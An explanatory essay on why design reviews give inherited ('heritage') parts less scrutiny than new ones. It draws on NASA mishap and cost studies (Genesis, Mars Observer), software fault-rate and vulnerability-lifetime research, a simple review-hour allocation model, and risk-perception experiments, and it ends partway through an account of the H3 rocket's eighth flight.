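# Why engineering scrutiny concentrates on new components and neglects inherited ones

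## What counts as inherited, and why it receives less review

Engineers seldom design a complex system from scratch. A new spacecraft or aircraft usually contains components, software, test procedures and specifications from an earlier one, reused because this saves money and because they have already worked. Reviewers tend to examine the new parts closely and the inherited parts more quickly, and several costly failures have started in the inherited parts. Much of the documented evidence comes from spaceflight, where agencies publish inquiries into their own accidents and engineers call equipment that has flown before "heritage".

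### Terms

An inherited part, or heritage part, is hardware, software, data or a procedure that a team reuses from an earlier system in a new one, with or without changes. The definition is deliberately wide enough to include a circuit diagram copied into a new box or a sentence copied from an old specification. *Heritage and Advanced Technology Systems Engineering Lessons Learned* (Barley, Bacskay and Newhouse, 2010) extends heritage beyond flight history to include the function the part performed, the environment it flew in, its connections to neighbouring equipment, and the documents, support equipment and experienced people that come with it. On this account, an unchanged part can lose some of its heritage, for instance when the engineers who understood it leave.

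The conditions of use are all the loads, inputs, timing, neighbouring parts and operators that a part meets in service. An interface is a point where two parts, or the work of two teams, must agree on signals, units, forces, timing or responsibility. Qualification means the tests and analysis showing that a design meets its requirements with margin, and it holds only for the conditions of use that the testers had in mind. A latent fault is present but has not yet caused a failure. It can remain in a part through any number of successful flights if none of them produces the condition that exposes it.

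Mars Observer, a NASA orbiter, fell silent in 1993 as it approached Mars. According to NASA's *Spacecraft Lessons Learned Reporting System* (1995), engineers modified many of its inherited subsystems so heavily that the heritage was lost. They left other subsystems unchanged, but those were designed for Earth orbit, and nobody requalified them for a three-year interplanetary mission. For example, engineers never fully qualified the transmitter's amplifier tubes for the shock of explosive devices firing on the spacecraft.

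### The reviews a design passes through

The two formal meetings that matter most here are the preliminary design review (PDR) and the critical design review (CDR). At the PDR, a team presents its overall design solution and its plans for assembling and verifying the system. At the CDR, it presents the detailed design, which can then change only with formal approval. *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's systems engineering requirements, lists several purposes for such reviews, including finding technical weaknesses and judging whether the work is ready for its next stage. NASA's *Critical Design Review for Unmanned Missions* (2000) recommends holding the CDR before fabrication and assembly of subsystems begin, while errors can still be corrected by changing a drawing.

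NASA's *Subsystem Inheritance Review* (1996) describes a separate review that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory holds for inherited parts. A board of knowledgeable people from outside the work meets before the preliminary design review, or together with it, to assess whether the inherited item suits its new use. One of its tools is a compliance matrix, in which engineers compare each requirement of the current project with the corresponding requirement of the old design and mark the differences. The board also examines the part's failure history, any waivers the earlier project granted, and any changes since the part last flew.

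The extra meeting is held because an engineer who inherits a circuit often lacks full information about why its designers chose as they did, and some of those choices may conflict with the new requirements. The designer of a new circuit has just made the choices in it and can defend them. An inheritance review supplies some of the missing information, but not all of it. NASA lists Mars Observer among the projects that used the process. That spacecraft's mission changed repeatedly over more than eight years of development, and the lesson JPL's engineers recorded was to repeat the review after every major mission change.

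### The NASA cost study

The broadest study of how reuse affects a project began as an inquiry into budgets. NASA's Discovery and New Frontiers programs fund planetary missions that scientists propose in open competition. At the time, each mission's cost was capped at $425 million for Discovery and $700 million for New Frontiers. Inherited equipment makes a proposal look cheaper and safer, so proposers have an incentive to claim it. When overruns became more frequent, the program office traced where the money had gone on five recent missions. Their costs had grown by 31 per cent on average, and one mission's by 50 per cent.

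Barley and colleagues traced cost and schedule growth in four of the five missions to optimistic assumptions about inheritance and about technology readiness, meaning how far engineers had already demonstrated a technology. The full report behind the paper, *Life Cycle Cost Growth Study* (Barley, Gilbert and Newhouse, 2010), gives the count as all five, as does the abstract *Heritage Systems Engineering Lessons Learned from NASA Deep Space Missions* (Barley, 2010). Four is the more cautious figure, and the argument does not depend on the fifth mission.

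One mission reused a science instrument that had already flown, to measure the same quantities at a different planetary target. Analysis then showed that the instrument needed significant changes to survive the higher radiation there. The project met its development milestones, but only by using all of the instrument's schedule reserve and nearly all of the cost reserve for science instruments. Another project claimed a high level of heritage for its propulsion system. The design kept changing, and cost growth put the mission at risk of cancellation. An independent assessment then found that the team could claim only a moderate level of heritage for the system it had designed. A third team claimed heritage for avionics (a spacecraft's electronics) that another project was still developing, and planned a lighter engineering process because of it. Its launch eventually slipped by a year.

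Barley and colleagues also describe a slower way for a part to lose its heritage. If the part runs too hot in its new position, engineers move it or shield it, and the added mass of the shielding forces changes to other equipment. With each step the part looks less like the one that flew, and it typically has not had the rigorous review that a new development would get.

One team relied heavily on an inherited design for a critical sensor circuit. Its engineers generally believed that an inherited circuit was more reliable than a new, unproven one and so needed less scrutiny. They shortened the technical reviews and missed a design flaw. The circuit failed in operation and caused the whole system to fail. The scientists recovered their data, but only after substantial replanning, unexpected workarounds and additional cost.

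This study has three weaknesses. The program office chose the missions because they had overrun, and it did not also study missions that reused just as much but stayed within budget, so the results cannot show how often reuse goes wrong. The main finding also groups inheritance with new technology. One of the overrunning projects was in trouble because it had to qualify advanced thermal, communications, composite and propulsion-tank designs at the same time, which had little to do with neglected old parts. Finally, Barley and colleagues had to piece the cost histories together from inconsistent documents and participants' memories.

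The most important limit is that Barley and colleagues were mainly explaining cost overruns and delays. They judged that the institutions' existing reviews usually caught technical problems in time to protect the mission, but too late to protect the budget. In many cases reviewers had raised the issues that later drove up costs, but project managers had not followed them up. Such a project needs earlier scrutiny of its inherited parts, and a manager who acts on it, more than it needs additional scrutiny. The sensor circuit is the exception, because the reviews themselves failed.

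### The Genesis switches

The inquiry into Genesis, a spacecraft that collected solar wind particles and returned them to Earth in a capsule, gives a fuller account of the same failure of review. The capsule carried acceleration switches, each containing a mass held by a spring. As the atmosphere slowed the capsule, the mass was supposed to compress the spring and close a circuit, which would start the timer for the parachutes. The circuitry came from Stardust, an earlier comet mission. But the electronics box on Genesis had a different shape, and when the designers rearranged the contents to fit, they turned the switches upside down. As a result, the masses could not compress the springs, no parachute opened, and the capsule hit the desert at 311 kilometres an hour.

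NASA's *Genesis Mishap Report* traces five errors to misplaced confidence in heritage. Systems engineers copied the parachute requirement from Stardust without reconsidering it, and the engineer responsible for the box did the same with the schematics. Presenters and reviewers paid less attention to the details of the firing circuits. A separate panel of outside reviewers did not examine the design or the method of verifying it, because they thought a heritage design was unlikely to have a fault.

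The remaining error was dropping a planned centrifuge test that would have shown which way the switches faced. Engineers decided to compare the Genesis drawings with the Stardust drawings instead, but the electrical engineer who did so lacked the background to read complex mechanical drawings and got it wrong. Engineers also ran a simpler test, but it checked only that current could flow. Management learned of the change from a single bullet point shown at two reviews, and nobody later remembered discussing it.

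Oddly, the box received the lighter review given to heritage items even though it was no longer really one. NASA (2013) quotes an official who recalled that one part of the team understood that repackaging the electronics had lost the Stardust heritage, while others never clearly did.

The investigators thought, in hindsight, that the standards for new hardware would likely have prevented the error or exposed it. Heritage was only one of the six categories of cause they identified. The systems engineering team was too small, and the critical design review for the whole electronics unit lasted four hours and covered 148 charts with little technical content. Those weaknesses might have let a fault in a new circuit through as well. But they were partly tied to the belief in heritage. Genesis had a budget reserve of only 11 per cent when NASA confirmed the project, and everyone involved accepted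 that small margin because they assumed the design was inherited.

Genesis and the sensor circuit should not count as two independent confirmations, because both examples may describe the same event. Barley and colleagues do not name the mission in their example, but Genesis belonged to the Discovery program and the two descriptions are very similar.

### Possible explanations

Reviewers may spend their time on whatever looks unfamiliar and treat the rest as settled. The problem may also lie at the boundaries between parts and between teams, where nobody is responsible for checking whether an old part suits its new surroundings. Past success may make engineers confident in a part, whether or not it has been tested under the conditions that matter next.

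Genesis fits all of these explanations. Its reviewers passed over the familiar circuit, several systems engineers each thought somebody else was responsible for the switch function, and the project team's confidence in the design came from Stardust. The explanations are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. Shifting reviewers' time to old parts does little good if the fault lies in a connection that no reviewer is assigned to examine.

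### Economising on review and neglecting it

There is also a reasonable argument that inherited parts receive less review because they deserve less. Many of the faults in proven parts have already been found and removed, and reviewers have limited time, which reviewing a part that rarely fails would take away from parts more likely to fail. Despite their criticisms, Barley and colleagues say that no one would deny that flight-proven systems reduce mission risk. JPL also lists avoiding the risk of unproven equipment as a benefit of reuse.

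Heavier scrutiny can also be wasted effort. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center buys many standard components, such as star trackers and reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft), from manufacturers that build them to standards different from Goddard's. *Goddard Develops Risk-Based Approach to Using Inherited Components* (2016) reports that the center first pressed manufacturers to meet its own requirements, but this did not work. Making a vendor change how it builds a familiar product is unlikely to improve the product. In slides on Goddard's inheritance risk assessment, NASA staff describe the aim as balancing the need to know everything against blind trust, and addressing real risks before paperwork.

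A short review is not necessarily a bad one. A team can reasonably skip certain checks if it has looked at the evidence about a part and its new conditions of use and concluded that they would add little. Skipping them because the part is inherited is neglect. Both reviews may take the same number of hours, so to tell them apart, one can ask the team which checks it skipped and what evidence it relied on instead. For the sensor circuit, the only answer was that the design was inherited, and a review should have established whether that justified confidence.

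Genesis is harder to classify because the engineers did replace the centrifuge test, with a comparison of drawings. This looked like a sensible way to save effort, and it might have been if a competent mechanical engineer had done the comparison. A substitute check has to be able to find the fault when the person assigned to it carries it out.

Evidence about a part can also become outdated. Barley and colleagues report early failures of reaction wheels on several recent missions, as well as workmanship problems found during assembly and testing, although reaction wheels have flown on hundreds of missions and most projects would call them proven. They advise projects to ask whether the manufacturer, process or materials have changed, and whether the earlier unit has operated for the full planned mission.

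### Where there is no second attempt

How far a low failure rate justifies less review depends on what happens after a failure. If engineers can bring a product back to the workshop, they can find and correct a latent fault after its first failure in service, at some cost. Even in spaceflight, a team sometimes gets the chance to correct a fault because another project encountered it first. In one case that Barley and colleagues describe, three projects shared a command system, and the one already in flight began to have unexplained anomalies. The two projects still on the ground sent engineers to join the investigation so that they could modify their own hardware, software or procedures if the cause also applied to them.

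The Genesis switches offered no such opportunity, because they had one task, at the very end of the mission, and nobody could repair them if they failed. Launchers are in much the same position. Europe's Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight in 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, because of guidance software inherited from Ariane 4. When Japan's H3 failed on its first flight in 2023, suspicion fell largely on inherited second-stage equipment. A good record makes a fault less likely and so reduces the value of each further check, but where the first failure means losing the whole mission, a modest check can be worthwhile even on a part that almost never fails. JPL's practice reflects some of this reasoning. The more critical, complex or risky the inherited item, the more likely JPL's engineers are to hold the inheritance review at the level of the individual subsystem or assembly.

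## Estimating how often new, modified and unchanged parts fail

How often inherited parts fail partly determines whether it is a mistake to review them only briefly. Genesis shows that an inherited part can cause a serious failure, but not how common that is. Estimating the failure rate requires counting both the failures that began in each kind of part and the parts of each kind in use. Accident inquiries identify where failures began in a few cases, but usually omit how many parts were in use. Software developers often have both counts, because they record which module (a self-contained piece of a program) they changed to correct a fault, and their records also show whether that module was new or came from an earlier system.

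### Fault rates in reused software

*Enabling reuse-based software development of large-scale systems* (Selby, 2005) examined 2,954 modules from 25 NASA systems of 3,000 to 112,000 lines each. It sorted them into new modules and modules reused without revision, with slight revision (less than 25 per cent) or with major revision (25 per cent or more). A correction that affected three modules counted as three faults. Selby's later slides, *Systems and Software Design Principles for Large-Scale Mission-Critical Embedded Products* (2008), give averages of 1.28 faults per new module and 0.02 per unchanged module. Multiplying these averages by the number of modules shows that unchanged modules had less than 1 per cent of the faults, although they were 28 per cent of the modules.

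Selby's systems were written in Fortran. In *An Analysis of Errors in a Reuse-Oriented Development Environment*, Thomas, Delis and Basili (1997) studied seven Ada projects from the same NASA environment. Ada makes reuse easier. They counted errors per thousand program statements from unit testing through acceptance testing. Unchanged components made up 38 per cent of the code but had 58 of the 916 errors, or about 6 per cent.

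| Origin | Selby: modules | Selby: faults per module | Thomas and colleagues: errors per thousand statements | Thomas and colleagues: errors that took over a day to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1,629 | 1.28 | 13.0 | 10.1% |
| Heavily modified | 205 | 1.18 | 14.0 | 17.7% |
| Slightly modified | 300 | 0.58 | 7.4 | 13.1% |
| Unchanged | 820 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 22.4% |

Errors in unchanged code were rare, but the last column shows that more than a fifth of them took over a day to correct, which goes against the general trend. Thomas and colleagues suggest that developers knew this code less well, or that earlier projects had already removed the easy errors. Finding and correcting errors still took 88 per cent less effort per statement in unchanged code than in new code.

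Developers do not choose modules for reuse at random, however, which may exaggerate the benefit. Selby found that the unchanged modules were smaller and made fewer calls to other modules, so some of them might have had few faults even if they had been new. In a separate analysis of 23 NASA systems, he found about eight times as many faults in the components with the most connections as in those with the fewest. Much of that difference comes from size, because it fell to about 1.7 times when he counted both faults and connections per thousand lines. That is far too small to explain the gap between new and unchanged modules. Small size does not explain the gap either, because small components in the Ada projects generally had more defects per statement than large ones, and unchanged components had few whatever their size.

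### Reuse outside NASA

The two NASA studies come from the same organisation, so they support each other less than they first appear to. Mohagheghi and Conradi (2007), in *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse*, reviewed eleven industrial studies published between 1994 and 2005, including these two. Five found a significant reduction in defects, faults or errors relative to the amount of code. None was a controlled experiment, and they warn that companies probably publish their successes with reuse more often than their failures.

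One of the larger studies in the review came from the telecommunications company Ericsson. Bazilchuk and Mohagheghi write in *The Advantages of Reused Software Components* that Mohagheghi and her co-researchers analysed more than 13,000 trouble reports, in which Ericsson's programmers recorded defects. One release of the system contained 470,000 lines of code. Mohagheghi and Conradi report that reused components had 44 to 61 per cent as many faults per line as the others.

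Of the faults in reused components, 37 per cent were severe, compared with 27 per cent in other components. Several parts of a system may depend on a shared component, and a problem in one could make the service unavailable or force a restart. But if those percentages hold across the releases, the reused components had about 60 to 84 per cent as many severe faults per line as the others. Bazilchuk and Mohagheghi add that fewer of the most severe defects in reused components appeared after delivery, which the researchers attributed to programmers giving them priority.

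Ericsson built its components to be shared between products, unlike a circuit copied from an old spacecraft. Mohagheghi and Conradi suggest that developers may design and test such components more thoroughly because a fault affects several products at once. Succi and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, compared two products. In the one with a reuse library planned for its field, units with more reuse had fewer customer complaints per line of code. In the other, where developers reused code as the opportunity arose, units with more reuse showed no such reduction. A part carried over for convenience may therefore have less of an advantage than the Ericsson figures suggest.

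### Faults that nobody looked for

All these figures count only the faults that somebody found. If developers test unchanged modules less because they trust them, they will find fewer faults, and the low count will seem to justify the trust. Mohagheghi and Conradi make the general point that finding few problems before release can mean either good software or poor testing.

In the Ada projects, testers running the assembled program during system and acceptance testing found 8.4 errors per thousand statements in new code and 0.7 in unchanged code. These tests run the old modules along with the new ones, so a difference in attention is unlikely to explain the twelvefold gap. But these errors were all found before the software entered service. The Ericsson study, which included faults found after delivery, reported a much smaller advantage for reused components.

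A short list of known faults can be misleading, because it may only mean that nobody has searched much for them. This was the case with OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. After the disclosure of a serious vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) in 2014, its developers greatly increased their work on the code, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

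### Why heavy modification can be the worst case

Heavy modification removed almost all the benefit of reuse in both NASA studies. Selby's heavily modified modules had 8 per cent fewer faults than new ones. Thomas and colleagues found slightly more errors per statement in heavily modified code than in new code, but the difference was not statistically significant. Slight modification kept part of the benefit, with 43 per cent fewer errors than new code. (Their text gives 59 per cent, which fits a different measure, the number of components each error affected.)

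Suppose a developer wants to change how an old component stores its data while keeping the operations that other components use. If the original designer confined the storage details to one place, the change is small. Otherwise the developer has to alter code throughout the component, and may remove too much of the old code or too little. Thomas and colleagues warn that the result can be more of a "hack" than a well-conceived component.

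The heavily modified components in the Ada projects were also the largest and depended on the most other units, so they would have been hard to change anyway. Selby found that developers spent more effort per module finding and fixing faults in heavily revised modules than in any other kind, including new ones. Mohagheghi and Conradi attribute this to the loss of the original design.

Heavily modified parts have about as many faults as new parts and are harder to repair. They may be the worst case because a project can still list them as inherited and review them lightly, as happened with the Genesis electronics box. The 25 per cent boundary in these studies is only a convention, and a small change in the wrong place, such as the turned switches on Genesis, can matter more than a large one.

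### How long security flaws survive

Studies of security vulnerabilities follow the same code for much longer, after it has entered service. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) traced vulnerabilities through fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers place unusual emphasis on security, over seven and a half years. At the end, 61 per cent of the lines of code predated the first version studied and had not changed since. Of the vulnerabilities reported during the study, 62 per cent had been present at its start.

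Old code's share of the flaws almost exactly matched its share of the system. This is much less favourable to old code than the NASA figures, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. Old code made up nearly the whole system in the early years and only 61 per cent of it at the end. Researchers also had the full seven and a half years to find flaws in it, and much less time to find those in the latest additions. Depending on the version, new or altered code had between 0 and 0.033 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and Ozment and Schechter expected these figures to rise as more reports arrived.

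An earlier study found that OpenBSD became more secure with age. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended that work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox web browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable over time, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. The improvement seems to come more from removing old flaws than from writing better new code.

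In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla argued that the data he examined could not rule out a constant rate of discovery in a given program over long periods. If the rate is constant, years of finding and fixing flaws have not noticeably reduced the number left, and a program's age is a poor reason for confidence in it. The OpenBSD results are evidence against a constant rate in OpenBSD, but one carefully maintained system cannot settle the question for less carefully maintained code.

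Attackers further complicate these estimates. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied the period between a program's release and the disclosure of its fourth vulnerability, and found a "honeymoon" at the beginning. *Blood in the Water* (Clark, Blaze and Smith), a separate summary of the work, explains that attackers take considerably longer to find the first exploitable flaws than later ones. This is odd, because the first flaws found are presumably the easiest, and mature programs tend to be more robust. Attackers probably need time to learn a program. Reused code shortens the honeymoon, since attackers may already have studied it elsewhere.

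So an unchanged program can become more dangerous to use even if its number of faults stays the same or falls, because attackers learn more about how to break it. A mechanical switch has no attackers, so this finding applies to inherited software, not to inherited parts in general.

AI models now contribute to this search. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its Codex Security tool had independently identified vulnerable patterns matching four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a long-established program that many home routers and other devices use to manage network addresses. When such a tool finds a flaw that has been in widely used code for years, either every earlier review missed it or nobody reviewed that code. Public access to code is weak evidence that anyone has read it carefully.

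But these discoveries do not show that old code is worse than new code. People run the tools on widely used programs, where a flaw matters most, and these are often old. To compare the two, someone would have to run the same search over known amounts of old and new code and count the flaws in each.

### Why accident reports give no failure rate

Accident reports have the same problem. Investigators write at length about costly and surprising failures, and the failure of a trusted part is more surprising than that of a prototype. When a new engine fails on a test stand, its engineers are not surprised and fix the problem, often with little notice outside the project. Nobody writes a report about an old valve that works on a hundred flights. Collections of engineering lessons therefore contain many trusted parts that failed and few that worked. Failures of new parts, such as the one on the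 eighth flight of Japan's H3, also make less memorable lessons about inheritance.

An invented example shows how much the missing count matters. Suppose an agency flies 100 spacecraft, each with 90 inherited parts and 10 new ones, and 20 missions fail, each because of one part. Investigators trace ten failures to inherited parts and ten to new ones. A reader of the reports would learn that inherited parts caused half the failures, which sounds alarming.

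However, the agency flew 9,000 inherited parts, and ten of them failed, or one in 900. It flew only 1,000 new parts, and ten of those failed, or one in 100. An inherited part was one-ninth as likely to fail as a new one, and inherited parts caused half the failures only because there were so many more of them.

The average for inherited parts can also be misleading. Suppose engineers had heavily modified 10 of the 90 inherited parts on each spacecraft, and these accounted for nine of the ten inherited failures. The modified parts would then have failed at a rate of one in 111, almost as often as the new ones, while the 8,000 unchanged parts would have had only one failure. A reviewer who treated all 90 inherited parts alike would spend far too much time on the 80 unchanged parts or far too little on the 10 modified ones.

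The software studies resemble this second version of the example. Unchanged parts are usually much safer than new ones, though most of that advantage disappears when engineers modify a part heavily. The studies do not support the claim that inherited parts cause more failures than their number would predict.

There is less evidence on unchanged parts put to new uses. The seven Ada projects were all simulators for one NASA division, so an unchanged component mostly still did the job it was written for. Until someone has compared the old use with the new, the low error rate of those components is therefore a poor estimate for an unchanged part in an unfamiliar setting, such as the Earth-orbit subsystems that flew on Mars Observer. Cases like Mars Observer show that unchanged parts can lose their advantage in a new setting, but not how often they do.

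## Dividing review effort among the parts

A team with a fixed number of review hours has to decide how many to spend on each part. If unchanged parts have fewer faults than new ones, as the software studies found, they should normally get fewer hours. A simple model shows how many fewer hours they should get and when they should get none.

### A model with two parts

Let p_i be the probability that part i contains a serious fault. If reviewers spend h_i hours on the part, they miss such a fault with probability exp(-k_i h_i), where k_i measures how easy the fault is to find. This formula assumes that reviewers catch the same fraction of the remaining faults each hour. With k = 0.02, they catch about 2 per cent of the faults in the first hour, half in 35 hours, and about 86 per cent in 100 hours. The first hours on any part are therefore the most productive.

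The expected number of serious faults that get past the review is the sum of p_i exp(-k_i h_i) over all the parts. If every fault would cause an equal loss, the team should make this sum as small as possible. One more hour on part i reduces it by about

p_i k_i exp(-k_i h_i)

The team gains by moving hours from parts where this quantity is smaller to parts where it is larger, until it is equal for every part under review. A part should get no hours only if its first hour, which is worth p_i k_i, would achieve less than the last hour spent elsewhere.

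Suppose a team has 200 hours for two parts, and k is 0.02 for both. The new part has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious fault and the old part a 4 per cent chance. The rule requires 0.20 exp(-0.02 h_new) to equal 0.04 exp(-0.02 h_old), so h_new exceeds h_old by ln(5)/0.02, or about 80 hours. The best split is therefore about 140 hours for the new part and 60 for the old one. Each part is left with a 1.2 per cent chance of an undetected fault, which gives an average of 2.4 missed faults per 100 projects.

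The gap stays at 80 hours however large the budget is. A team with 1,000 hours should spend 540 on the new part and 460 on the old one, because after the first 80 hours on the new part, the two are equally worth reviewing.

Suppose that new conditions of use raise the old part's chance of a serious fault from 4 to 12 per cent. The table gives the expected number of missed faults for four ways of dividing the 200 hours.

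| Hours on new part | Hours on old part | Missed faults if old part's p is 4% | Missed faults if old part's p is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 60 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 113 | 87 | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 200 | 0 | 4.4% | 12.4% |

A team that does not notice the change and keeps to 140 and 60 hours does only slightly worse than the new best split of 113 and 87. A team that exempts the old part from review misses almost three times as many faults as it needs to, because it gives up the most productive hours on the old part for the least productive hours on the new one. Spending even 20 hours on the old part would recover much of the loss, reducing the 12.4 per cent to 8.6.

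### When exemption is justified

Under the same rule, a part should sometimes get no review. If the team in the example has 80 hours or less, it should spend all of them on the new part. If it has 200 hours, it should not review the old part if the chance of a serious fault there is below about 0.4 per cent.

The division of hours therefore depends heavily on how much safer the old part is. The new modules Selby studied had about 64 times as many faults as the unchanged ones, and at that ratio the new part would get all 200 hours under the rule. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, new code had about 11 times as many errors per statement, which would leave about 40 hours for the old part. These ratios include faults of every kind, not only serious ones. A team can rely on them to exempt an old part from review only if the part's conditions of use have hardly changed.

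Unequal losses can be included by multiplying each part's term by the loss its failure would cause. If the old part's failure would cause five times as much loss as the new part's, the larger loss offsets its lower probability of failure, and each part should get 100 hours.

Faults in an inherited part may also be harder to find, for instance because the engineers who understood it have left. Halving k for the old part in the original example hardly changes the best split, which becomes 143 and 57 hours. Each hour of review on the old part is less effective, but more faults remain there to be found, and the two effects nearly cancel. Expected missed faults still rise from 2.4 to 3.4 per cent.

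If k is zero, extra hours of review do not help. More time on the Genesis drawings, for example, would probably have achieved little, because the engineer comparing them could not read them properly. Suppose the team in the example spends 60 hours on a check that cannot find the old part's fault, and the chance that the part has one is 12 per cent. The team then misses 13.2 per cent, which is worse than if it had openly exempted the old part and spent the 60 hours on the new one.

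The model is too simple to set a real schedule. It treats parts separately, so it leaves out faults in the connections between them. Nobody knows p or k exactly, and experts can be badly wrong about how much they know. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of including the true height, and none did. The table shows, however, that a moderate error in p makes little difference as long as every part gets some review.

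### How organisations direct attention

Few teams would exempt a part from review if they saw the choice set out like this. Usually the part gets little review because nobody is thinking about it.

*Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) offers a general theory of how this happens. Managers can attend to only a few issues at a time, and they act on those few. Which issues they attend to depends more on their situation than on their personalities. The firm largely creates that situation, because its rules, resources and working relationships determine which problems reach which people, and in which meetings.

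Ocasio cites field experiments on littering by Cialdini and his collaborators as evidence that the situation affects what people do. People dropped less litter in clean places than in littered ones, but they dropped even less where there was a single piece of litter. The researchers attributed this to the single piece reminding people of the rule against littering. In a design review, one marked difference between the old requirements and the new might similarly prompt reviewers to question a part they would otherwise have accepted. This is a guess by analogy, since the experiments did not involve engineers.

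Ocasio also draws on a distinction between controlled and automatic processing. A new driver has to think about changing gear, but an experienced driver doesn't. Automatic processing comes from long practice and is hard to alter or suppress. An engineer who has approved the same valve on many projects may approve it again without considering whether this project is different.

The theory implies that whoever writes the agenda for a design review has already decided much of what will be examined. If a new engine gets an afternoon and the inherited electronics get one chart, even conscientious reviewers will leave knowing much more about the engine. The Genesis managers were in this position with the cancelled centrifuge test.

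Ocasio's paper builds a theory from earlier research and does not measure how engineers divide their time, though other researchers have looked for a link between attention and quality in the car industry. Under the theory, old parts should get more attention when a rule puts them on the agenda, as JPL's inheritance review does. If the theory is right, neglect comes from the way a team organises its reviews, which the team can change.

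### Why new technology is easier to worry about

People also find some dangers easier to imagine than others. Slovic and colleagues describe a mental shortcut called availability, in which people judge an event likely if they can easily recall or imagine examples of it. This often works, because common events are usually easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

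In one set of studies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated how often 41 causes of death occurred. They generally knew which causes were the most and least common, but they thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, which killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicides were about as common as fatal strokes, which were about 11 times as common.

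Newspapers had similar biases. Combs and Slovic examined two American newspapers over a year and found more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. After allowing for the true death rates, the correlation between people's estimates and the number of deaths reported was 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues caution that this does not prove newspapers caused the errors, since people's opinions may also influence what newspapers print.

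Slovic and colleagues conclude that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows. Their example of a new technology is recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers publicly raised the remote possibility that new organisms might escape and cause contamination. They soon regretted it, because the debate turned to increasingly frightening scenarios and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

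By the time a team plans its review, a new component could easily seem even riskier than it is because everyone has spent months discussing it. Engineers have read its test reports, compared alternative designs and argued about it in meetings, and each of these gives them another way to imagine it failing. For an inherited valve, they have only a reference to an old document.

This is an inference from the judgements of students and voters, and engineers have better information about their own equipment. The research also concerns how memorable a hazard is, which depends on more than newness. An old part that failed last year would also be memorable, and so seem risky. And since new parts do have more faults on average, reviewers who rely on availability will often look at the right parts. Their mistake is to favour new parts too heavily, which matters most when an old part gets no review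 at all.

### The fault-tree experiments

Reviewers can also overlook a part because it is missing from their list of possible problems. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied whether people notice such gaps. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches, and engineers use it to check that they haven't missed any. The experiments used a fault tree for a car that would not start.

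The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". One group of college students saw this tree, a second saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and other engine branches. All three groups read in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. Each student then estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips were due to each branch.

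People who saw the full tree assigned about 8 in 100 failures to "all other problems". In the second group this figure only doubled, when it should have risen to about 47 because that category now had to include the three missing branches. The students in that group assigned most of the missing failures to the three systems they could still see, so those systems seemed more important to them than to the first group.

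A further experiment repeated the result. It also found that people who saw a tree with some causes removed thought the car was more likely to start, although only the diagram had changed. This second finding may matter more for reviews.

The researchers repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still did not fully correct for what was missing.

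The students may reasonably have assumed that a diagram from a researcher included the important causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against the possibilities that people cannot easily think of the missing causes or that the categories are ambiguous. Which explanation is right may make little practical difference to a design review, because reviewers will overlook a part missing from a list whether they trust the list or cannot think of the part themselves.

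Applying these results to design review assumes that reviewers treat a list of project risks much as the subjects treated the fault tree, since nobody in the experiments reviewed a design or decided how to spend a limited number of hours. If they do, a team that leaves an inherited part off its list will underestimate the risk from "everything else", spend more time on the parts that remain, and feel safer than it should. The old part gets the exemption in the last row of the table because the team never estimated its p, not because the team judged p to be low.

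Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, warns against assuming that small psychology experiments describe people in general, let alone particular experts such as engineers. He expects engineers to be fairly reliable at finding errors in a design, because people are good at recognising signs of trouble they have seen before. Omissions are harder to find. An expert who judges a fault tree to be complete is probably comparing it with trees they have seen before, and may accept a gap that does not resemble any earlier one. If all the earlier trees left out the same inherited part, its absence will look normal.

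### The eighth flight of H3

The eighth flight of Japan's H3 rocket, on 22 December 2025, lost a navigation satellite because of a newly designed structure, joined by a method that was also new. This is a counterexample to the idea that reviewers simply concentrate on whatever is new, because they should then have been least likely to miss a fault in a difficult new technology.

The fault was in the payload support structure, a truncated cone that connects the satellite's mounting to the rocket's second stage. It consists of four panels, each an aluminium honeycomb between thin carbon-fibre skins. According to *H3 ロケット 8 号機打上げ失敗の原因究明に係る報告書* (2026), the investigation report by Japan's space agency, JAXA, engineers joined the panels with fasteners on the earlier H-IIA rocket, but for H3 they bonded them under heat with carbon-fibre strips called splices.

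When investigators repeated the bonding process, the area between two heaters became hotter than expected. This weakened the adhesive that held the skin to the honeycomb, and the trapped air expanded and pushed the skin away, leaving a gap. On the eighth flight, the shock from the nose fairing's separation probably made such a gap spread until the whole structure buckled. The satellite then dropped into the rocket and damaged a pipe that pressurised the hydrogen tank. There is no record of the condition of this area on the lost structure, but JAXA found similar gaps at nearly all the joints of the finished structures it inspected afterwards.

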